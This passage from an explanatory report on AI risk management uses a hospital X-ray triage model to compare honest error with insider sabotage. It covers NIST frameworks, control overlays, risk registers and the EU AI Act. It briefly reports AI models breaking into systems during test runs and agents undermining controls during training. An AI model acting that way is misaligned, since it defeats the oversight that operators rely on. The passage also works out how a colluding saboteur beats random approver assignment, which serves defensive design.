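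Monitoring also affects the two groups differently. HSA recommends warnings and alarms for slips, because someone who sees a warning can correct the mistake at once. A saboteur who saw the same warning would learn that he had tripped an alarm. The hospital can warn any radiologist who changes 50 labels in a minute, but keep secret the other patterns that its security staff look for.

Least privilege, approvals, logs and backups work against both honest mistakes and hostile insiders because they limit or reveal what an action does, regardless of the motive. But an insider may delete the backup before the original, and an automatic backup can overwrite good files with bad ones. The hospital therefore needs an older copy that no single person can delete, and it has to practise restoring from it. The NIST text in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization* includes an option to require two people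 to approve moving or deleting a log record. Even a perfect log is of limited use if people share logins, as OpenAI's agents had been doing before the July breach.

### What the older mapping supports

Cebula and Young matched their taxonomy to the third revision of SP 800-53, and their appendix seems to show that nearly all the controls for inadvertent or deliberate acts address both. They assign 123 controls to inadvertent acts and 120 to deliberate ones, with 116 in both groups. Five of the seven controls assigned only to inadvertent acts concern maintenance. The four assigned only to deliberate acts cover remote access, wireless access, training records and the contingency plan.

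The overlap is less significant than the count of 116 shared controls suggests, because 88 of them come from six families that Cebula and Young assigned whole. As a result, emergency lighting is listed as a control on fraud. Some of the differences are also hard to defend. Enforcing access rules appears only under inadvertent acts, although it also stops a saboteur. Backups appear under neither heading, because Cebula and Young connect them with faulty software, systems and processes. They assign security training to inaction, which covers people who don't know that they need to act but leaves out developers who act on a wrong plan. The appendix lists controls to consider but gives no evidence that any of them works.

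An organisation that uses the mapping now also has to correct the control numbers. SC-30 covered virtualisation in the third revision but covers concealment and misdirection in the fifth. NIST's contents list for the fifth revision also includes several entries on people that the 2010 mapping lacks. Developer screening (SA-21) belongs with hostile acts. Secure defaults (SA-8(23)) and "human factored security" (SA-8(27)) belong mainly with error, and position descriptions (PS-9) could help with both. The latest release, announced in August 2025 (NIST, 2025), concentrates on software updates and patches, so it hardly affects this part of the catalogue.

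### How two-person approval fails

Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before a change takes effect. It can fail because the second person isn't paying attention or because the two are working together, and a remedy for one problem may not solve the other.

If engineers propose 200 changes to the X-ray system in a year and ten of them contain an honest fault, an approver who reads every change and spots 80% of the faults lets two through. If she reads only half the changes, she catches four faults and lets six through. Adding a third approver may help less than the hospital expects, since each approver can assume the others have read the change.

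The hospital can measure inattention by occasionally adding a harmless fault to the queue and recording who catches it. Anthropic ran this kind of test with a programming agent, and only 13.6% of the paid testers refused the planted command. An inattentive approver also helps a lone saboteur, who needs no accomplice if he can submit his change late on a Friday among thirty others.

Planted faults won't expose collusion, because a colluding approver can reject every fault that comes from anyone else and approve only his accomplice's. To address collusion, the NIST text in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* suggests rotating the people who approve.

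Assigning approvers at random protects less against collusion if people can resubmit their requests. Suppose ten people may approve changes and two of them are colluding. If the saboteur can choose his approver, he succeeds every time. If the software picks at random from the other nine, his accomplice gets the request about 11% of the time. But if he can withdraw a request before anyone opens it and resubmit it to a new random approver, his chance of reaching the accomplice within ten attempts is 69%. The software should therefore send a resubmitted change back to the same approver.

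Rotating approvers doesn't reduce inattention, and it can let more honest mistakes through, because an approver who is new to a piece of code may not see what is wrong with it. A hospital with three engineers also can't rotate them much. It would do better to have someone from outside the team recheck a random sample of approved changes, which could catch either an honest mistake or a deliberate attack.

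### Conflicts between the two sets of controls

Reason argues that an organisation can't find the situations that repeatedly lead to mistakes without detailed reports of mishaps and near misses, and that staff report only where there is trust. He says that the complete absence of such reporting in the Soviet Union contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. But these reports can also help a hostile insider. For example, an honest employee might warn colleagues that the import account can change labels without leaving a log entry. A saboteur who read that warning would know which account to steal.

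The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by repairing the log before it circulates the report. If the repair will take months, the hospital can tell the people who use the import account first and everyone else later. Some details of how it detects tampering should stay secret permanently. Sending every report only to the security team would be a poor compromise, because the staff who could recognise the same fault elsewhere would never hear of it.

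Deciding when to punish is harder, because the threat of dismissal may deter a saboteur but also gives the technician who installed the wrong file a reason to keep quiet. Reason reports that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless, so an employer who punished every lapse would mostly punish blameless ones. He wants organisations to build a *just culture*, in which staff share an understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts.

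That line differs from the one between error and attack. A technician who skips a calibration check to get home early has made an error but is still to blame for it. At Chernobyl, operators deliberately broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another, but nobody calls them saboteurs. An employer who promised to punish only sabotage would have to excuse conduct like theirs.

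A promise of leniency also gives a saboteur an excuse, since he can claim he relabelled 30 scans by mistake. The promise should therefore cover only honest mistakes, and investigators should check each report against the log. Staff may find the promise easier to believe if their reports go first to a safety team that has no say in discipline and passes on only the cases where the evidence points to intent.

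Monitoring can leave a hospital knowing less than it did before if staff work around it. HSE attributes most rule-breaking to people who want to work efficiently, often with badly designed equipment or unworkable rules. If the labelling tool takes a minute to log each change, radiologists may export the list to a spreadsheet, correct it there and load it back in one batch. The log then has one entry under one name instead of 200.

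HSE recommends making violations easier to detect, so it doesn't regard monitoring as the problem. It also wants employers to make rules practical, explain the reasons for them and involve staff in writing them. It gives no figures on how often monitoring leads to workarounds, but the hospital can get its own figures by comparing the number of labels that changed last month with the number of changes logged.

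### Evidence from other industries

The evidence for open reporting comes more from accident investigations and case studies than from controlled comparisons. Reason took the 90% figure from a 1997 article on aircraft maintenance, and the figure doesn't show that a blame-free policy leads to more reports. An AI company shouldn't use it either, since its engineers work under different rules and with less settled procedures.

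Reason finds his best examples in *high reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. Social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. These organisations had almost no catastrophic failures over several years. Their staff expected errors, rehearsed familiar failures and tried to imagine new ones. But the researchers chose to study successes, so it is hard to tell whether these habits prevented accidents or whether less fortunate organisations had them too.

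These lessons may carry over to AI. Ee and colleagues observe that industries with layered defences tend to share serious consequences of failure, complex technology and uncertainty about what could go wrong, and much of this applies to advanced AI. But they also note that AI systems' opaque decisions make failures hard to learn from. An air traffic controller can usually explain how he misread a screen, but an engineer who reports that a model did something strange often can't explain why it did, so the report is less useful to the next engineer.

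The events of 2026 give a little direct evidence. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs, where it discovered break-ins by its own models. This fits Reason's account of high reliability organisations, which treat a failure as a sign of a wider problem. OpenAI's earlier repair of its package service was more like the local fix that he warns against.

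In another incident, Anthropic blamed human error for leaving internal files publicly accessible in March 2026. HSE advises investigators to go further and find out why the person failed. The reason might be a confusing menu, a rushed deadline or a setting that makes files public unless somebody changes it. Unlike human error in general, these are problems a company can correct.

Evidence from accident prevention is a poor guide to hostile insiders. In an emergency, high reliability organisations hand control to the experts on the spot, and Reason thinks this works partly because everyone understands and shares the same goals. A saboteur doesn't share those goals and may be one of the experts. Requiring two approvals for everything would be dangerous, however, and in the text at myctrl.tools, NIST tells organisations to consider that risk where public safety requires an immediate response.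 For an AI system, a sensible compromise is to let any one person stop a run but require two people to restart it. A saboteur could still waste much of the hospital's time by stopping runs, but couldn't put a dangerous system back into service alone.

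## How NIST's documents assign risks and controls to stages

The hospital now has a long list of things that could go wrong with its X-ray system and a longer list of controls. It still has to decide who will apply each control, at what stage of the system's life, and what evidence would show that they did. NIST has written five documents that help with these decisions for AI systems. Each divides the work differently, and most deal mainly with attackers. Three are drafts or under revision.

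### The Framework's four functions

The six lifecycle stages tell the hospital when work happens. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the work itself falls under four functions:

- *Govern*: managers set policy and decide who is responsible for what.
- *Map*: a team works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure*: testers and analysts find out how serious those risks are.
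- *Manage*: the organisation decides which risks to treat, treats them and responds to incidents.

Govern applies at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system and at particular stages. NIST breaks each function down into outcomes, which specify a result but not a method. Under Measure, for example, one outcome is that the system has been shown to be valid and reliable (Measure 2.5), and another is that its security and resilience have been evaluated (Measure 2.7).

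The Framework therefore covers both error and attack, but under separate outcomes, neither of which requires anyone to record what started the harm. A hospital will probably treat two swapped columns of labels as a reliability problem if a technician swapped them by accident, but the same swap is a security problem if a saboteur made it. If the hospital gives the two outcomes to different teams, each team could assume the other is checking the label file.

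*Appendix A* to NIST's Framework assigns different TEVV tasks to each stage. During planning and data collection, the tasks mostly test assumptions, such as that the training scans resemble those from the emergency ward. During model building, testers validate and assess the model. At deployment, they check the whole system in its working environment, including whether users understand what they see. NIST also says that the people who verify and validate should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate. This guards against a tester's blind spots and stops a dishonest tester from approving his own results. To follow this advice, a hospital with only one data scientist would have to bring in someone else.

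NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no separate stage for retirement, but one outcome under Govern (1.7) is that the organisation has a safe procedure for phasing systems out. Somebody at the hospital should therefore be responsible for the old keys and leftover copies of the model.

NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, reports that it has more than 200 suggested actions and twelve categories of risk. The categories include "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, "information security" and "human-AI configuration", which covers how people interact with the system. They can serve as a checklist, but they don't sort risks by cause. For example, if an attacker's hidden instruction leads a chatbot to invent a dose and a nurse believes it, the event belongs in all three of these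 categories.

### Documents that start from attacks

NIST's catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2, does not cover unintentional errors. It sorts attacks partly by whether they occur during training or after deployment. The 2025 edition gives each kind of attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output.

SP 800-218A is for organisations that develop generative models and other large general-purpose models. It adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's existing list of secure programming practices, and arranges them by practice instead of by stage. It is mainly about security, but it also recommends checking training and fine-tuning data for poisoning, tampering and bias before use, so one check addresses both sabotage and a badly chosen source. The hospital is unlikely to build such a model itself, but it could require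 a supplier to follow the document. In an earlier version of the overlay project's page, NIST (2025) proposed mapping SP 800-53's security controls to these practices, "resources pending".

The overlays come closest to telling an organisation what to do. An *overlay* is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for *predictive* AI, which produces scores or forecasts as the X-ray model does. NIST's method has three steps:

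1. Match the attacks in AI 100-2 to the SP 800-53 controls that would prevent or limit them.
2. Identify which of those controls the organisation should already have.
3. Adapt the selected controls to a particular use.

The outline has two example uses, predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants.

For the second step, NIST assumes that the organisation has already applied NIST's standard controls for systems of "moderate" impact. That level may be too low for the hospital, since federal rules class a system as high impact if a security failure could be expected to cause deaths. NIST has asked reviewers whether to keep the assumption.

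The outline describes eleven controls in detail and lists 48 more as candidates. Each detailed description has a space for attack codes but none for honest mistakes, although several of the controls would catch such mistakes. For impact analysis (CM-4), studying the effects of a change before making it, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift or make the output less accurate. The warning describes an error, but the only code next to it is the one for evasion. A security team that searched the overlay by attack code could easily miss that the control would also catch a technician's wrong contrast setting.

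Similarly, NIST says a key objective of a control on denial-of-service attacks (SC-5(3)) is to stop the organisation from overloading its own system by retraining the model without limit, which can happen without an attacker. The candidate controls also include automatic voltage control and alarms on environmental conditions, which are useful when equipment fails by itself.

The 59 controls in NIST's outline include none from the families on staff training and personnel, presumably because the organisation should already have those controls. The omission of two-person approval (AC-3(2)) is harder to explain, since it can stop both mistaken and hostile changes. NIST says the list is incomplete, so two-person approval may still be added.

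NIST applies least privilege (AC-6) to AI agents and other software as well as to people. It suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a general guide to managing security risks. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply it to AI in three areas:

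| Area | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protecting AI systems and their parts | Controlling who can replace the X-ray model |
| Defend | Using AI for cyber defence | Having an AI tool search the access logs |
| Thwart | Resisting attacks that use AI | Preparing billing clerks for convincing fake invoices |

Each area applies to all six CSF functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has a table for each function, with considerations for all three areas and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome. The AI Risk Management Framework also has a "Govern" function, with different outcomes, so a hospital that uses both frameworks should write down which "Govern" it means.

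Secure and Thwart correspond roughly to two of the three categories that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2024, attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The department's third category, failures in design and implementation, has no area of its own in the Profile. The Profile still covers errors that weaken security, such as an administrator leaving a folder open. Errors can also fall under Defend, since staff may trust an AI tool that overlooks an intruder, and Mondaq reports that the draft emphasises human oversight in that area. A radiologist's misunderstanding of a correct score is largely outside the Profile's scope.

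Megas and colleagues present the Profile as an addition to existing frameworks. They say the AI Risk Management Framework covers responsible use broadly and points to NIST's security frameworks for cybersecurity risks, while the overlays give more detailed help with choosing controls. This division is reasonable, but the hospital has to follow references between documents to learn which control goes with which risk.

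### Names, status and legal force

Readers looking for the current drafts now need to search for both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, and agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued.

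NIST has renamed the Profile's project page *Cyber SI Profile*, but the draft it links to is still called the Cyber AI Profile. The control overlays, formerly COSAiS, became COSIS on 20 October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The new names don't change what a system does or which controls it needs.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the 2023 edition as "being revised", and NIST still listed the revision as in progress in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those deletions wouldn't require changing the six stages or the four functions, though NIST may decide to make other changes. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

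NIST published the preliminary draft of the Profile on 16 December 2025 and closed comments on 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, and the Profile's page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Two workshop reports followed in August, but neither is a new draft of the Profile. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers the first workshop. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January 2026 workshop, where themes included the need for consistent AI terms and the stability of the Profile over time.

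The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish the first for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but the project page listed no public draft as of 20 October. NIST also planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it covers | How it divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 edition current; revision in progress | Error and attack | Six stages, four functions |
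| AI 100-2 | Final, 2025 edition | Attack | Type of attack, including when it happens |
| SP 800-218A | Final since July 2024 | Mainly security; some checks also find errors | Development practices |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline of one overlay; no public draft | Attack codes, with controls that often catch errors too | Training, deployment and maintenance, plus "continuous" |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft; comments under review | Mainly attack | Three areas, six security functions |

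All five are voluntary for private companies. US federal agencies, however, must apply SP 800-53 itself to their information systems, including AI systems, unless they are national security systems. The unfinished overlays add no requirements yet, but an agency could use the outline to help decide how to apply controls it already needs.

Voluntary guidance can still affect a private organisation, for example if a customer writes it into a contract. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. That is a prediction about a preliminary draft, so the hospital shouldn't yet rebuild its security programme around the profile. It would do better to record which recommendations it followed and why it rejected the others.

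### What a stage assignment adds

The May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security lists the data risks that apply at each of NIST's six stages. Malicious modification starts at stage 2, Collect and Process Data, and drift starts at stage 5, Deploy and Use.

The starting points help with planning. At stage 1 the hospital has no scans that someone could alter, but it can already decide who will be allowed to edit them. It can compare new patients with the training set only after new patients arrive.

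The stages are less helpful for finding causes. Drift noticed at stage 5 may result from a choice at stage 2, such as collecting old scans from a ward that has since changed its equipment. An error can start before stage 2 if the people planning the system misunderstand what the radiologists need. Honest errors also have no clear starting point of their own, because the agencies list several of them under malicious modification.

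A guide from RAND assigns 15 families of controls to four phases. A *family* is a group of related controls, such as those on access or on audit records. Eleven of the 15 families appear in every phase, so a reader of the table can use only the other four to tell the phases apart.

NIST's overlay outline has much the same pattern. Of its eleven detailed controls, five are "continuous", a sixth applies to training, deployment and maintenance, and only the other five are limited to particular phases.

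This doesn't make stages useless, because the same control can involve different people and objects at each one. Take access control at the hospital:

| Stage | What the control protects | Who has to act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and Process Data | The labels on the scans | Head of the imaging data team | List of accounts that can edit labels |
| Build and Use Model | The training code and settings | Lead developer | Record of who started each run |
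| Deploy and Use | The model file on the server | IT operations manager | Result of an attempt to replace the file |
| After retirement | Old keys and copies of the weights | IT operations manager | List of cancelled keys and destroyed copies |

A table that only ticks "access control" four times leaves this out. The stage is worth recording when it leads to a named owner and specific evidence. If every cell in a row would have the same owner and evidence, one entry marked "continuous" is enough.

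Assigning a control to one stage can also give people a reason to ignore it at others. NIST assigns protection against data theft (SC-7(10)) to deployment and maintenance because it assumes that theft may do less harm during development and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That assumption would be a poor one for the hospital, whose training set contains thousands of patients' scans. Microsoft's accidental exposure of 38 terabytes also began when staff were updating training material, well before any customer used a product.

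The outline also assigns threat modelling (SA-11(2)) to training and deployment but leaves out maintenance. This is odd because the overlay's two example systems both learn from new results after installation. If a new clinic starts sending scans in the second year, it brings new machines, new staff accounts and perhaps a new supplier. The hospital should treat each retraining as a return to the training phase and review its threat model first.

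Monitoring after deployment needs more guidance than the other stages. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A hospital can assign a risk to the "Operate and Monitor" stage without having a good way to detect it.

MITRE's SAFE-AI method divides a system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the AI platform and its tools, the model, and the data. For each element, the assessor reviews known threats, many of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and identifies the SP 800-53 controls that apply to them. The assessor then checks whether the controls in place address the AI version of each threat.

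Suppose the hospital has software that raises an alarm when a program file changes. A general audit would credit the hospital with an integrity control. Under SAFE-AI, an assessor looking at the data element would consider poisoned training data and ask whether the software also covers the label file. The software may well not cover it, because staff change labels every day and would constantly set off the alarm.

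Sorting by element helps keep track of anything that lasts through several stages. The label file has much the same custodian before the first training run and before the tenth, so it is less likely to lose its owner between stages. But because ATLAS leaves out accidents, a team using SAFE-AI needs to ask how each harmful change could also happen by mistake. The team should also record the stage, because protecting a label file from editing matters most before training and does nothing for a model that has already learned the wrong labels.

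### One entry in a risk register

A *risk register* lists an organisation's risks, with an owner and a planned response for each. Every quarter, the hospital fine-tunes its base model for the X-ray system on 50,000 labelled scans. One entry in its register might read, "Someone makes an unauthorised or mistaken change to the fine-tuning data." The numbers and job titles below are invented, but the controls and Framework outcomes are NIST's.

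| Field | As an error | As an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A technician's import script swaps "urgent" and "routine" on 1,500 scans from one clinic | Someone using a former contractor's account relabels 30 chosen scans |
| Likelihood of the change | Moderate: three bad imports in two years | Low: a judgement about who has access and a reason to do it |
| Likelihood of harm afterwards | Very low: a random check of 500 labels almost always finds the fault | High: the same check usually misses the changes |
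| Stage | Enters at Collect and Process Data; staff can catch it before training | May enter after the last check on the data; may appear only in Operate and Monitor |
| Framework outcome | Validity and reliability (Measure 2.5) | Security and resilience (Measure 2.7) |
| Main SP 800-53 controls | Change control (CM-3); impact analysis (CM-4) | Restrictions on who can make changes (CM-5); integrity checks (SI-7) |
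| Owner | Head of the imaging data team | Information security officer |
| Evidence | Approved change request; label counts before and after; results of the random check | Access log that the data team can't edit; hash of the approved file, compared again when training starts |

The likelihoods of harm differ so much because of the random check. If 1,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 500 should contain about 15 of them, and the chance that it contains none is around one in four million. If 30 labels are wrong, the sample contains none of them about three times in four. NIST's 2012 table for combining the two ratings gives the error a rating of "low" and the attack a rating of "moderate", although the error happens more often.

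Those ratings depend on the check. If the hospital cancelled it to save two days of a radiologist's time and had no other way to find bad imports, each one would be very likely to cause harm, and the combined rating for the error would rise from "low" to "high". The rating for the attack would hardly change, since the check does little against attacks. The register should record this dependence, because the person who cancels the check may be thinking only about attacks.

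"Unauthorised" and "hostile" also mean different things. A radiologist might correct 40 labels without asking for approval because she can see they are wrong. An approved developer might deliberately corrupt labels as part of a change that his manager has signed. CM-5 and SI-7 would flag the radiologist's helpful change but not the developer's attack, so an alert from either control is weak evidence of an attack, and the absence of alerts from both doesn't rule one out.

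The hospital can guard against the authorised saboteur by requiring a second approver to compare the changed labels with the scans, which would also catch many honest mistakes. Provenance (SR-4) belongs in both columns too, because it helps after either sabotage or a mistake.

Each column has an owner, and either owner should be able to stop the training run before anyone knows the cause of a problem. Otherwise, the data team may find strange labels and pass them to the security team, which looks for an intruder while the run goes ahead as planned.

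Some evidence, such as a signed change request or a tidy access log, only shows that people followed a procedure. It doesn't prove that the labels are right or that a thief couldn't get in. To test the controls directly, the hospital could put a deliberately swapped file through the import process once a year and see whether anyone stops it. It could also have a tester with an ordinary staff account try to change 30 labels between approval and training. Both results belong in the register next to the controls tested.

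Filling in the entry requires most of NIST's documents. The likelihoods come from SP 800-30, the stages and outcomes from the Framework, the attack's classification from AI 100-2, and the controls from SP 800-53. The overlay outline gives detailed advice on CM-4 but so far only lists CM-3, CM-5, SI-7 and SR-4 as candidates.

### Separate publications for error and attack

NIST treats errors and attacks in different publications and has no single procedure for joining them, which is a fair criticism of these documents. The hospital's error has no code in AI 100-2. If the hospital starts from the overlay, it may never list the faulty import script as a risk, and if it starts from the Framework, it gets an outcome to achieve but no list of controls. The documents also divide a system's life differently, so "deployment" in the overlay covers parts of two or more stages in the Framework.

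NIST covers misuse in a separate draft, AI 800-1, which sets out objectives and practices for managing it and includes appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

Some of this separation is reasonable. New attacks appear every few months, and NIST can update a catalogue of them without reopening a framework that thousands of organisations may have built into their policies. Security engineers and clinical safety staff also need different amounts of detail. SP 800-53 already covers both human error and attack with one set of controls, which includes more entries on error than the overlay outline suggests.

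The criticism also doesn't account for SP 800-30, which gives assessors one procedure for both error and attack. The hospital can use it as the main procedure, take attacks from AI 100-2 and outcomes from the Framework, and add the harms that involve no breach of security. But it has to do the matching itself, which is a lot of work for an organisation with a small IT department.

NIST hasn't answered the criticism directly, but its plans for responding to incidents come closest. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories. The first, "AI Under Attack", covers adversaries who compromise an AI system's security, for instance by poisoning its data or stealing the model. The second, "Misuse or malfunction", covers harm from an AI system's use or failure when its security hasn't been compromised.

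These categories don't separate error from attack. A criminal's use of a chatbot to help build a weapon is in the same category as a chatbot's hallucination, because neither involves breaking into the AI system. The division is useful for deciding whom to call first, since a break-in needs a security team. It is less useful for prevention, because only the criminal will adapt to new safeguards.

The hospital's faulty import script doesn't fit neatly into either category. It wasn't an attack, because there was no adversary. It also doesn't fit the second category, harm without damage to a security property, because it damaged the integrity of the data. Raunak and Cihon also give a broader working definition of the second category, which includes any harm caused by developing an AI system, and the script would fit that. Official guidance should settle how to classify ordinary data errors, because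 they are likely to be common.

In a talk at the workshop, Sean McGregor used three categories: accidents, security incidents and misuse. He pointed out that misuse becomes a security incident when a hosted model has guardrails against the request. If a patient gets the hospital's chatbot to write a payment demand, that is a security incident if the chatbot is supposed to refuse, but only misuse if the hospital never made such a rule. Two hospitals could therefore classify the same fraud differently, depending on what each had forbidden.

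NIST now plans to bring its guidance on the two kinds of incident closer together. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, deals with cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, though the road map has no deadlines.

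One guide in two parts would be an improvement if both parts shared the same first steps. Someone who finds 1,500 wrong labels doesn't yet know whether Part A or Part B applies, and shouldn't have to guess before stopping the training run and saving the logs. NIST could put those actions in a shared opening section and direct readers to one part or the other once they have evidence of the cause.

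NIST has published separate guidance for AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the three US agencies released in October 2026 for developers whose agents take uninstructed actions that undermine controls during training or evaluation. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The practices don't cover a hospital's reporting agent in everyday use, so the hospital would have to adapt them and add them to its own register.

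## How European law and standards divide the duties

NIST's documents are voluntary for private companies, but the European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding. One of its articles covers error and attack in separate paragraphs.

If a company sells the X-ray system to European hospitals as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, the Act classes the system as *high-risk*. The company is the *provider* because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the hospital is the *deployer* because it uses the system. A hospital that built the system for itself could be both.

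### Article 15: resilience to errors and to attackers

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider can meet this requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. The X-ray company might show, for example, that a scan the model can't process goes to the front of the queue instead of disappearing. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If radiologists hurry through low-ranked scans, miss some disease and label those scans "routine", a model retrained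 on their labels will repeat its own mistakes with more confidence.

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", which can cause harm even without an attacker.

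The wording sets a higher standard for errors than for attacks, since defences against attackers only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The difference may not matter much in practice, because the article's first paragraph requires only an appropriate level of robustness.

Insiders fit badly into this division. A former contractor who still has a working password is an unauthorised third party, but a staff radiologist who deliberately mislabels scans has authorised access and isn't obviously a third party. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who does the poisoning, so it probably covers her, and a provider that planned only for outsiders would be taking a legal risk. If she mislabels the scans by mistake, the closest rule is in a different article, Article 10, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible.

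### Article 9: intended use and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The process has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
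3. Evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems. The definition does not mention intent, so a clinic that runs the adult model on children's scans by mistake has misused it in the legal sense. An AI agent that keeps resubmitting one patient's scan to get it read sooner could also fall under the definition.

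The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* reads Article 9 as also requiring an assessment of use by a malicious actor. This reading makes sense for predictable abuse, such as patients asking a hospital chatbot to write false payment demands, but it is harder to apply to a new kind of attack that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The drafting leaves a gap, because the fourth step refers only to the first, which covers intended use alone. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated in all the steps. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding by themselves. A provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

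The provider must show that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. It must first design risks out as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual about children's scans is therefore not enough if the software could reject those scans. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would be hard to blame the provider if nurses at a hospital share passwords. The recital adds that providers don't have to retrain the model to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so.

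Article 9 also requires testing before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This works well for errors, since the company could set a limit of 0.1% for missed collapsed lungs and use a random sample to show that the system meets it. To show resilience to attackers, the company would also need a red team's findings.

### Who must comply, and when

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

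| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Provider | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 9 and 15, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Provider | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
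| Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |

The 2028 date would normally apply to the X-ray system. But Annex III lists systems for emergency patient triage, so the company should check whether the earlier date applies.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could sell its first copy in July 2028 and keep selling identical copies without meeting Article 9 or 15. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system would otherwise be exempt. The exemption could discourage a company from correcting a serious error or weakness if the correction would count as a significant change.

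Medical device companies also don't yet know how far the duties under Articles 9 to 15 will apply to them. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit those duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

The hospital's own duty under Article 4 mainly addresses human error. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support staff in learning about it, without having to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A short course might satisfy the new rule, but trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors, which suggests that such a course wouldn't prevent overreliance.

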